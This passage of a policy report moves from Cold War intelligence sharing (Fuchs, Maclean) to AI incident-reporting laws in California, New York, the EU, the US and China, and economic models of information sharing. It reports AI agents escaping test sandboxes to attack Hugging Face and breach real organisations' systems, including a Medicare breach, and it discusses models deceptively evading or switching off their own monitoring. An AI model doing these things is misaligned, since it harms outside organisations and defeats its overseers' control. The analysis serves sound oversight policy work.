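The arrest itself had a larger effect on nuclear cooperation. British government historians write in *What's the Context?* (2020) that talks between Britain, the United States and Canada stopped when police arrested Fuchs, but that the fundamentals of the relationship held. That reading is fairly generous, because the three countries' plans to work together much more closely on nuclear weapons collapsed, and relations on nuclear matters recovered only in the mid-1950s. Intelligence-sharing seems to have continued largely undisturbed.

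Fuchs was only partly to blame for the lost years. A 1946 American law had already barred officials from giving nuclear research to any foreign country without explicit authority, and in January 1950 Britain had angered Washington by recognising Communist China. But the case gave Americans who distrusted British security a strong example. The British government responded with "positive vetting", a more intrusive check on people in atomic work, partly to reassure those critics.

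Secrecy between allies had also helped cause the leak. According to MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, Dick White, later head of MI5, thought Fuchs had been angry that Britain and the United States were withholding vital information from the Soviet Union, then their ally against Germany. Fuchs also ignored the restrictions between Britain and the United States, giving classified American information to British scientists as well as to his Soviet contacts after the 1946 law.

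### Donald Maclean, whose name MI5 kept back

Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had spied for the Soviet Union since the 1930s, worked at the embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. He became a secretary of the Combined Policy Committee, which managed the exchange of atomic secrets among the United States, Britain and Canada. In 1947 he and Fuchs, also a Soviet agent, attended one of the committee's conferences, which dealt with what the allies could safely tell one another.

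The Venona telegrams mentioned a source codenamed Homer. In April 1951 codebreakers read a telegram from June 1944 that said Homer's wife was in New York with her mother, expecting a baby. This matched Maclean, who by 1951 headed the Foreign Office's American department. Nobody had suspected him before the decrypts, according to The National Archives' *Burgess Maclean revelations*.

MI5 did not tell the FBI that it had identified Maclean as a Soviet agent. On Friday 25 May, Maclean left his home in Surrey with Guy Burgess, another Soviet agent, and the two went to the Soviet Union. The FBI learned about Maclean only after he had gone, at least 25 days and perhaps as many as eight weeks after codebreakers read the decisive telegram, depending on when in April they read it.

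MI5 had withheld little more than a diplomat's name from the Americans. American codebreakers worked on the same telegrams, but the British had the staff records that showed which diplomat matched the clues.

MI5 worried about what an allied service would do with Maclean's name and kept it from the FBI, but Moscow still learned it. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who handled British intelligence's liaison with the CIA and the FBI in Washington, already knew the name. He had seen the Venona material and recognised Maclean, and he helped to get a warning to him.

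Telling the FBI probably would not have prevented the escape, because the bureau could not arrest Maclean in England. But it could have spent those weeks quietly checking his American contacts. An American assessment later concluded that all information about joint atomic planning up to his flight had undoubtedly reached the Soviet Union, and the FBI would have had a head start on working out what that included.

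MI5 had several possible reasons for its silence. It needed another confession, and a leak could have warned Maclean before anyone questioned him. Fuchs had embarrassed Britain only a year earlier. Sharing had also gone badly for MI5 before. In 1938 it told the FBI about a German spy in New York, hoping to establish a permanent link. According to West's *The Complicated Relationship Between MI5 and the FBI* (2019), J. Edgar Hoover, the bureau's director, had the man arrested without informing MI5, which spoiled a wider round-up in Europe. Hoover had grievances too. During the war, for example, he discovered that British intelligence had broken a promise by targeting foreign embassies in Washington.

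It is hard to say which reason mattered most. The National Archives' *Confessions from the Cambridge Five* announces the release of MI5's file on its liaison with the FBI from 1949 to 1955, which is the obvious place to look for an answer. The decision may not have involved the whole government, or even all of MI5. According to Coldspur, a researcher's blog on intelligence history, MI5's head, Percy Sillitoe, did not know everything about how his counter-espionage staff were dealing with the FBI and CIA, and the foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, heard of the escape several days late. A blog is weaker evidence than the files, but if it is right, some of the people responsible for relations with Washington did not know what MI5 was withholding.

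The escape damaged the British more than the original secret could have. Burgess had not been a suspect, and when he left too, suspicion fell on Philby. His superiors recalled him from Washington and put him on leave, according to Burnett's *How a poorly drafted telegram spelled the decline and fall*. The FBI and CIA then had to wonder what they had told Philby, Britain's liaison officer, since he arrived.

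### Originator control with three services

Originator control slows sharing when a third country is involved, because the service that supplied the intelligence must first consent. Suppose a Canadian officer's source in a foreign ministry reports that the ministry is paying a contractor to copy code from an American AI developer.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Canadian service tells the FBI, on condition that the report goes no further |
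| 4 | The FBI finds that the contractor works in the developer's London office, and asks Canada for permission to tell MI5 |
| 11 | Canada agrees to a version that does not name the ministry |
| 12 | MI5 receives it and asks, through the FBI, whether it may tell the developer |
| 18 | Canada agrees that MI5 may tell one security manager |
| 19 | The developer suspends the contractor's account |

Waiting for consent took 13 of the 19 days. The developer also learned less than the FBI did, because the version it received did not name the country that was paying.

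The FBI could try to get around the rule by telling MI5 only that a particular contractor works in London, which the FBI had found out for itself. But MI5 would ask why an American agency was interested in that person, and an honest answer would reveal the Canadian report. If the FBI told MI5 about the report anyway and the source came to harm, Canada might send the FBI nothing next time.

Without the rule, Canada might not have told the FBI at all, so it is wrong to count all 13 days as a loss. But the Canadians could have avoided much of the wait by attaching a shorter version on day 1 that the FBI was free to give to MI5 and the developer. They would have had to consider their source's safety then instead of on day 4, but only once.

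Another barrier is the NOFORN marking, which American officials put on documents that no foreign national may see. Corbett and Danoy (2022), in *Beyond NOFORN*, urged the United States to drop the restriction entirely for representatives of its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) who work inside American intelligence agencies. Even these representatives can evidently be barred from reading reports that their own governments need.

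### Walsh's account of cheating between allies

Intelligence partners can easily cheat each other. *Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, by James Igoe Walsh, explains that a sender can make up a report, withhold a true one, or exaggerate how good its sources are. A recipient can deliberately give the report to a third country, or lose it to a spy on its own staff. The other side may never find out, since both services hide their sources and files.

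Walsh argues that governments share intelligence even with partners that might cheat, provided they can detect the cheating and limit the harm it does. They can restrict sharing to subjects on which their interests align, spell out what each must provide, inspect each other's work, threaten to cut off benefits, or help to reorganise a partner's security service. Inspection and reorganisation usually mean that the stronger state supervises the weaker one, which accepts this in return for money, protection or intelligence.

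The United States supervised West German intelligence closely. The CIA placed staff in every department of the Gehlen Organization, the forerunner of the West German intelligence service, insisted on knowing who worked there, and paid much of its costs. Britain's interests were closer to America's, so the United States accepted lighter controls. Under the UKUSA agreement, the partners adopted common security procedures and limited who could read shared reports, and many Americans worked at listening posts on British territory.

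If Walsh is right, allies should share most freely where each can see what the other has. The Fuchs and Maclean cases fit this fairly well. Britain and the United States both had codebreakers working on Venona, so neither could easily hide a decrypt from the other. The Americans couldn't see as much of MI5's interviews with Fuchs or its inquiries into Maclean, and they had to wait for news of them.

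MI5's silence about Maclean could have annoyed the FBI without breaking the UKUSA agreement. Walsh describes very extensive sharing under the agreement, with three general exceptions: bilateral or commercial matters, sensitive counter-intelligence, and material that came from a third state. The investigation of a British diplomat was highly sensitive counter-intelligence. The agreement was also about intercepted communications, not MI5's investigations.

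The theory does less well at explaining what happened after Maclean fled. The FBI could then see that MI5 had withheld his name, and one would expect some punishment or closer supervision. The suspension of nuclear talks in 1950 was not a response to this kind of withholding, since it followed Fuchs's arrest and came before the FBI had waited long for information. Walsh notes that Anglo-American sharing continued after the spies were discovered, and attributes this partly to American officials' knowledge that the Soviet Union had penetrated their own government too. When Canada's prime minister told President Truman in 1945 about Soviet espionage in Britain and Canada, Truman said there must be something similar in the United States. That explains why Washington forgave Britain for having spies, but not why it forgave MI5 for hiding one, unless the Americans needed British intelligence too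 much to object.

One agency in a government may also know something that another does not. Coldspur's *Dick White’s Devilish Plot* describes which British and American agencies normally dealt with each other: codebreakers with codebreakers, the Foreign Office with the State Department, MI5 with the FBI, and Britain's foreign intelligence service with the CIA. Information could cross the Atlantic between one pair of agencies without reaching the agency that needed it.

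Weaker partners can also distrust stronger ones. In a review of Walsh's later book, *The International Politics of Intelligence Sharing*, in the CIA's own journal, Webb wondered whether allies would share less after WikiLeaks published large numbers of American military and diplomatic documents.

### What changes when companies own the secrets

In 1950 governments owned the atomic secrets and employed most of the people who knew them. AI developers are private companies, and a government usually knows about an incident only what the developer has told it or its own spies have found out. An ally may do better to ask the company directly, as the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) did after the Medicare breach, without needing Washington's permission. Information Age reported that the ASD contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September 2026, the day after it heard about the breach, and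 then helped to arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco.

Going directly to the company removes a step, but also an independent check on the company's account. American and British codebreakers could compare their readings of the same telegram, whereas Australia could check OpenAI's account only against its own server logs. If an American agency had seen OpenAI's internal records, it could have pointed out the mistake about credentials in the company's first email.

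A company can also act much like the originator in the Canadian example. Suppose a developer tells the FBI in confidence that someone has stolen its code. The company may be willing to let the FBI tell MI5, but not want the news to reach a British regulator or a court where customers might sue. American legal protections for companies that share information do not bind a foreign regulator. The FBI would therefore have to ask the company what it may pass on, and lawyers in both countries might want to review the company's answer.

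Developers with staff in several countries make some of this easier. A company in California can revoke a London engineer's access within minutes, whichever government provides the warning, but searching the engineer's flat still requires the British police. If the company tells only the FBI, the British will depend on the FBI to tell them. If it tells both governments on the same morning, originator control doesn't apply, because neither has to pass the information to the other. A multinational developer can do this more easily than any intelligence service, because the information is its own.

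Commercial rivalry gives allied governments a reason to say less. The British, French and Canadian governments each want their own country to have strong AI companies. An American official who tells one of them that a developer has lost its code also reveals that the developer's security is poor. The ally could use that information when choosing a company to run its health service's software. UKUSA's exception for commercial matters suggests that even the closest partners never expected to share all such information. Allies had similar rivalries in the 1940s, when Fuchs secretly gave American secrets to British colleagues while Britain was building its own bomb.

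Bargaining power also differs, because most of the leading Western developers are American, so allies will more often ask for news of incidents than supply it. Allies can still offer information in return. A foreign service may have a source in the state that is paying the thief, and a foreign victim has logs that the developer cannot see. Walsh also notes that a country with less intelligence to trade can offer other things in exchange, such as diplomatic support.

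### Who told Australia

There is no sign that the United States government had any part in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia itself, and the timeline that Information Age compiled from the tabled papers mentions no American agency up to 19 September. According to Cyprus Mail, Anthony Albanese said there had been no notification "at all" before 10 September, which, taken literally, rules out an earlier warning from Washington. No public information shows whether any American agency had heard of the breach by then, so the agencies may have had no information to withhold.

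National AI safety and security institutes could in principle exchange such news. Australia and the United States were founding members of an international network of these institutes, which governments set up in 2024 mainly to cooperate on research and model testing. An institute that hears from a developer about a misbehaving agent would know whom to call abroad, and would probably understand the report better than whoever reads a public tip-off inbox.

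The tabled timeline contains no indication that a foreign institute warned Kate Conroy, the general manager of Australia's AI Safety Institute, before Conroy contacted Services Australia about the breach on 19 September. If one had, Conroy would probably have made contact sooner.

An exchange between governments could easily be absent from these papers, which are largely messages between a minister's office and the agency that runs Medicare. A warning from America's National Security Agency would more likely have gone to the ASD, and probably neither agency would publish it.

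## What reporting laws now require of AI developers

Several laws require AI developers to tell a government about some spies, thefts and misbehaving agents, but no law requires them to report every case. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act contain rules for the companies that build the most capable models. In the United States, a developer may also fall under rules for critical infrastructure, listed companies and defence contractors. China's main rule covers computer networks in general and sets reporting deadlines in hours.

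| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Required content | Onward sharing | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, any suitable authority, such as the police | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Optional, to the governor, legislature, state agencies and federal government | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
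| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services; any suitable authority for 24-hour reports | The same four items | Optional, to other government bodies | Exempt from public-records requests | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
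| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Timeline, harm, victims, chain of events, model's role, corrective action, root cause | Between the Commission and national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
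| US, critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, awaiting its final rule) | Organisations that the final rule designates | Reasonable belief that a covered cyber incident has occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA | Affected systems, impact, method, suspected attacker if known | CISA must inform relevant federal agencies within 24 hours | Exempt from public-records requests; limits on use in lawsuits and by regulators | Subpoena, then court action |
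| US, listed companies (SEC) | Companies with publicly traded shares | Determining that a cyber incident is material | 4 business days, unless the Attorney General allows a delay | The public | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company | Immediate publication | None | SEC enforcement, including fines |
| US, defence contractors: cyber incidents | Contractors with protected defence information on their systems | Discovering a cyber incident | 72 hours | Department of War | Affected contracts, systems and information; any malware found | Allowed for purposes such as counter-intelligence | Protection for the contractor's own information | Contract remedies and fraud suits |
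| US, defence contractors: espionage | Companies cleared for classified work | Learning of actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage | Promptly | FBI, with a copy to the clearance agency | Written account | To other investigators | Government secrecy rules | Loss of clearance |
| China, 2025 incident measures | Network operators | Discovering an incident above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most others | Cyberspace regulators; also the police for critical infrastructure | Time, place, type, severity, effects, measures taken | Up to national authorities within an hour for the gravest | Officials must protect commercial secrets | Fines, heavier for concealment |

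### California's definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an event qualifies only if it is one of these:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them out, that "results in death or bodily injury"
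- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

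A spy could copy all the weights of a company's best model, and the company would not have to tell OES unless the theft led to an injury. That injury might happen a year later in another country, and the company might never learn that its model was involved. The reporting category for weights does not cover training code or recordings of meetings.

The 24-hour deadline has a similar gap. It applies when a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". If thieves took the weights yesterday and have threatened to use them in an attack tomorrow, the theft has not hurt anyone yet. On a literal reading, it therefore isn't a critical safety incident, and neither deadline has started. A court might read the definition less literally, since the Act is to be construed liberally, and few companies would keep quiet about such a threat anyway.

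The Act's exception for testing covers only deception by a model during tests designed to bring that deception out. If a model injured someone after escaping from a hacking test, the developer would still have to report it. Press accounts have overstated this exception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the agent incidents known so far fall outside the Act mainly because they did too little damage.

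The report can be short. OES must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Act doesn't require the developer to name a suspect, explain how the person or agent got in, or list other organisations that may be at risk. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, the Act excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest mistake in an early report should not lead to a fine.

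Every developer above the computing threshold has to report, but the Act sets penalties only for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million including affiliates. Only the Attorney General can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

OES or the Attorney General may pass a report to federal agencies, but must first "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. OES could therefore receive a report of espionage and decide not to forward it to the FBI. The public cannot obtain reports through a records request, but the Act has no safe harbour that would prevent their use as evidence against the developer.

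The Act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. If a contract for a classified military network has a secrecy clause, the developer might not have to report an incident there to the state, though the federal customer would probably know about it.

Two other provisions could give the state information before anyone is hurt. Large developers must send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. They must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. If a company committed in its framework to reading its agents' logs every week and didn't, the Attorney General could seek a penalty.

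Another part of SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General or a federal authority. It defines a critical safety incident more broadly, including access to weights that results in damage to or loss of property. This broader definition mainly affects which employees are protected, because the law covers those responsible for managing the risk of such incidents. It could protect a security engineer whose job is to prevent the theft of weights, but it doesn't change the company's own duty to report.

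### What California has said about reports received

Cal OES has not published how many reports it has received. Its web page for the reporting portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, explains what developers and members of the public can file but gives no figures. The office must send the legislature its first annual summary by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed that due date and showed no report filed. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and few companies train models large enough to qualify, so it may contain little more than a count.

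At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. She also said it was no secret that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If the first count of reports is zero, outsiders will not know whether no incident qualified or a company failed to report one.

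Governments heard about the attack through other channels. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The statement discloses more than OpenAI's written reply to Greg Casar, but it gives no dates.

Anthropic described a similar voluntary effort at the August hearing. According to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru, the company's cyber threats policy manager, said that Anthropic had reviewed 141,000 test logs after the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems through test environments mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped the testing and told the organisations. Guru said that one of the incidents had affected no customer data, and nothing in the description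 suggests the injury or billion-dollar loss that would have required a report to the state.

SB 53's supporters intended it partly to gather evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Contributors and advisers to the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which must report incidents, and OES, which receives the reports. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

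### New York's 72 hours

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a critical safety incident almost word for word as California does, so New York won't require developers to report a theft of weights that hurts nobody either. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have covered stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that wording when it brought its law closer to California's.

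The main improvement is that a developer will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The 72 hours can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department already receives notices of cyber incidents from banks and insurers within 72 hours, so its staff know how to handle a first report with few details, but they are not counter-espionage officers. The office may forward reports to "other governmental entities", which is broader than California's list of recipients. The phrase does not exclude foreign governments, though it is hard to say whether a state financial regulator would ever send a report to one.

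Each large developer must also give the office the names of three people who will answer inquiries from the office or other government bodies. This requirement is meant to help officials enforce the Act, but a federal officer could probably also contact these people to warn a developer.

Like California's penalties, New York's apply only to large developers, but they are slightly tougher, with a maximum of $3 million for each violation after the first. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, explains that victims cannot sue under the Act.

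California and New York would both let a developer report under an equivalent federal rule instead, if the state office has designated one. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every such report when they send the report to the federal government, but California would not. There is no comprehensive federal AI law yet. If Congress passed one with its own reporting duty, California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) might see developers' reports only if federal officials chose to share them.

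### Europe's staged deadlines

The EU's AI Act applies to more models and milder harms than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

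- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An agent that destroyed €10 million worth of equipment would probably qualify, although the same event would be far below California's billion-dollar threshold.

"Without undue delay" is vague, so the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns it into fixed periods. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows the Code has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses, as Meta did, still has to report and must show compliance in some other way. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report:

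| Harm | Days after becoming aware of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights or a model copying out its own | 5 |
| Death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 |

The Code is the only one of the three AI regimes that requires a company to report stolen weights even if nobody has been injured. It does not define how serious a breach has to be before it must be reported, so the developer makes the first judgment, but a signatory could hardly argue that the complete theft of its best model was minor.

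Signatories must also report much more detail than California requires. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must describe the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and the root cause. They must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Few companies know the root cause of an incident within five days, so much of this detail will come in the updates.

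The Code also covers how developers discover incidents, the stage where most of the delay in the Medicare case arose. Signatories must look for incidents in outside sources such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other third parties a clear way to report problems. These measures might have helped uncover the agents' posts on the German wiki, which were public, but they would help less with an incident recorded only in a developer's own logs.

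The Act's largest gap may be that it does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI model before the provider puts it on the market. A developer could argue that an incident like the Medicare breach, which involved a model not intended for release, falls outside the Act. The Commission could respond that a test that breaks into a real website is no longer a laboratory test. The Code evidently provides for reports on models copying out their own weights, which could well happen before release.

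The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a provider to fix it or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine for a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's limit. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Reports to the AI Office are confidential, so the public cannot count them or see which ones missed a deadline.

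### American rules written for other purposes

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, would fill some of the gaps in the state laws. It covers organisations whose disruption could harm the country's security, economy or public health. They must tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a covered incident has occurred.

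The reporting duty does not bind anyone until CISA's final rule takes effect, and the White House was still reviewing that rule in November 2026. CISA's 2024 draft would cover most larger organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably cover the biggest AI developers. Companies would have to report a serious loss of confidential data from their networks, which could include stolen model weights even if nobody was injured. They would not have to report a recorder hidden behind a television, because it involves no attack on a computer system.

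CIRCIA also has the clearest rules on what happens after a report arrives. CISA must make the information available to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, which limits at least part of the escalation delay. Nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a report, and regulators cannot punish it using information they obtained only from the report. SB 53 has no such safe harbour. If a company fails to report, CISA can ask for the information, then issue a subpoena, and then have the Justice Department take the matter to court.

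The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. The rule applies to Alphabet, which owns Google, and to Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and it would apply to a private developer once it listed its shares. A company must publish a filing within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response.

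This filing is public, so the thief can learn that the company has noticed the incident at the same time as officials learn of it. The SEC therefore allows a delay if the US Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a further 60, for a total of 120. A company normally requests a delay through the FBI, which wants to hear from it as soon as it decides that the incident is material. The duty to inform investors gives a company that fears publicity a reason to call the FBI within hours.

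A defence contractor must report a cyber incident to the Department of War within 72 hours of discovering it if the incident affects a system that holds protected defence information. It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days in case investigators want them. The definition of a cyber incident includes potential harm, so the contractor cannot wait for proof that anyone took something. But a developer that sells a chatbot to the military may keep its unreleased models on a different network, and this rule might not require it to report a theft from there.

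The other duty requires companies cleared for classified work to promptly tell the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage at any of their locations. Of the American rules here, this comes closest to requiring a company to report a spy on its staff. "Possible" is a low threshold, and the company need not establish which country is involved. The duty can apply even if the suspected engineer never worked on a classified project. However, the rule sets no deadline in hours or days, and a developer without such a clearance has no equivalent duty. Cleared companies must also report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger's attempt to get secrets from an employee, to the agency that oversees their clearances.

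### China's deadlines in hours

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China, which includes AI developers. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report a sufficiently serious incident, and the sector's supervisors then have half an hour to pass the most serious cases to the national cyberspace regulator. Most other companies have four hours to report to the provincial cyberspace regulator, which has another hour to pass on the most serious cases.

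The duty to report depends on how severe the incident is. An incident qualifies if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), even if nobody is injured. A developer that lost valuable code to a hacker could easily pass the financial threshold, but the rules cover network attacks and failures, so they might not apply to an employee who photographed a screen.

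Because a company cannot learn much in four hours, the measures let it report the basic facts first and the cause later. It must then submit a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident. A company that reports late or hides an incident can expect a heavier penalty if serious harm follows. One that had taken reasonable precautions and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none.

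As written, China's system is by far the fastest in the table, and the only one besides CIRCIA that sets a deadline for officials to pass reports on. The texts do not show whether Chinese developers comply. All the reports go to Chinese authorities, so a foreign company whose systems a Chinese agent had entered could not count on being told.

### Incident reporting in 24 countries

Most countries' reporting systems are less developed than any of these. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Six countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Seven had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Sixteen had them for detecting and monitoring risks, and 14 participated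 steadily in international bodies and shared standards.

In this sample, countries were twice as likely to attend international meetings on AI safety as to have a working channel for cross-border warnings. Australia, which learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, fits this pattern.

The assessment comes from a writing group based mainly at Chinese institutions, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and European and other foreign organisations. The group cautions that it is not a ranking. The assessment excludes military uses, and because it relies on public information, it would miss a private channel between two intelligence services. It may also give credit for procedures that nobody has used, possibly including California's portal.

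### How a deadline starts

Every deadline in the table runs from when the company learns or decides something about an incident. An investigation can therefore delay a report by taking longer to establish that an incident happened or to decide that the law covers it.

Suppose that on 3 June a developer's monitoring software flags an agent's traffic to a hospital. On 8 June an engineer reads the log and sees that the agent got into the hospital's network. On 10 June the hospital tells the developer that a patient missed treatment and suffered serious harm. On 1 July the developer's investigators conclude that the agent was responsible.

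SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the critical safety incident but does not define "discovering". If it means knowing about both the agent and the injury, the report is due on 25 June. If the company may wait until it is sure that the agent caused the injury, the report is due on 16 July.

New York leaves less room for that argument. By 10 June the company has probably learned enough for a reasonable belief, so its report would be due on 13 June. The test depends on the facts the company has, so it cannot delay the deadline by declining to draw a conclusion. However, the Act sets 72 hours from a determination "or" 72 hours from learning those facts, without adding "whichever comes first". A company could claim the later date, though that would make the reasonable-belief test pointless.

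Under the EU's Code, a company must report once it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. The break-in might count as a serious cybersecurity breach. If so, the company would have to report it by 13 June, five days after the engineer read the log, even if the hospital had never called. The report on the patient would be due on 25 June.

The SEC's four-day deadline would not start until the company decided that the incident was material. The rule requires the company to decide "without unreasonable delay", so it can take time for a genuine investigation but cannot put off the decision indefinitely.

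Deciding whether an incident must be reported can take longer than establishing what happened. For example, if a model secretly switches off part of its own monitoring and nobody is hurt, California and New York require the developer to report it only when the incident demonstrates a materially increased risk of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss. Researchers at the same company could reasonably disagree for weeks about whether it does. If they decide that it doesn't, the company sends no report, and SB 53 does not require it to record the decision or show it to anyone.

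None of the three AI regimes states whether the unread alert of 3 June counts as discovery. American privacy rules for health care handle a similar problem by treating a breach as discovered on the day when reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Such a rule would matter more for AI developers, because their software logs far more than people can read. It would also raise the question of whether detection by an AI model counts as discovery, since a developer may use one model to monitor another, and that monitor could detect an incident days before any employee does.

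Without such a rule, a company that reads its agents' logs once a quarter has longer to report than one that reads them every day. The EU Code requires companies to look for incidents, and California can hold them to their own safety frameworks, which reduces this advantage somewhat. But the Code focuses on outside sources, and in California each company decides how much searching to promise in its framework.

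## Economic models of reporting, delay and withholding

A legal deadline changes what a company does only if the company would lose more by ignoring it than by meeting it. Economists model this choice by assigning companies and governments a few possible losses and probabilities, then working out what each would do to keep its own losses down. They can use these models to work out whether a penalty or a warning makes a company more or less likely to report, and where two incentives conflict. They can't tell how large the effect is, because hardly anyone has measured what an AI developer loses by reporting an incident or by hiding one.

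### Free-riding between companies

The oldest of the three main models covers companies that voluntarily share information with one another. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) modelled two firms that each spend x on security and lose L in a breach, which happens with probability P. Each firm chooses x to minimize P × L + x, so it stops spending when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. If its partner shares a fraction θ of what it learns, then in the simplest version the firm is as safe as if it had added θ times the partner's security budget to its own.

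Suppose, using invented numbers, that two firms would each spend 10 on their own, and they agree to share half of what they learn. Each firm now spends 6.67 and gets the equivalent of another 3.33 from its partner. Each is as safe as before and spends a third less.

If firm 1 then stops sharing, firm 2 gets nothing from it and goes back to spending 10. Firm 1 still receives half of what firm 2 learns, worth 5, so it needs to spend only 5, which is 1.67 less than under the agreement. Firm 2 now gains nothing by sharing, and if it stops too, both firms spend 10 again. Gordon and colleagues proved that when firms can choose how much to share, they share nothing unless someone gives them another reason to.

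In this model, firms can share information at no expense and without risking embarrassment or lawsuits, and neither firm profits when the other suffers a breach. The sharing agreement still collapses, because a firm that shares information gives its partner a reason to spend less on security, which leaves the partner with less to share in return. AI developers compete for the same customers, so their incentive to share is probably weaker than in the model.

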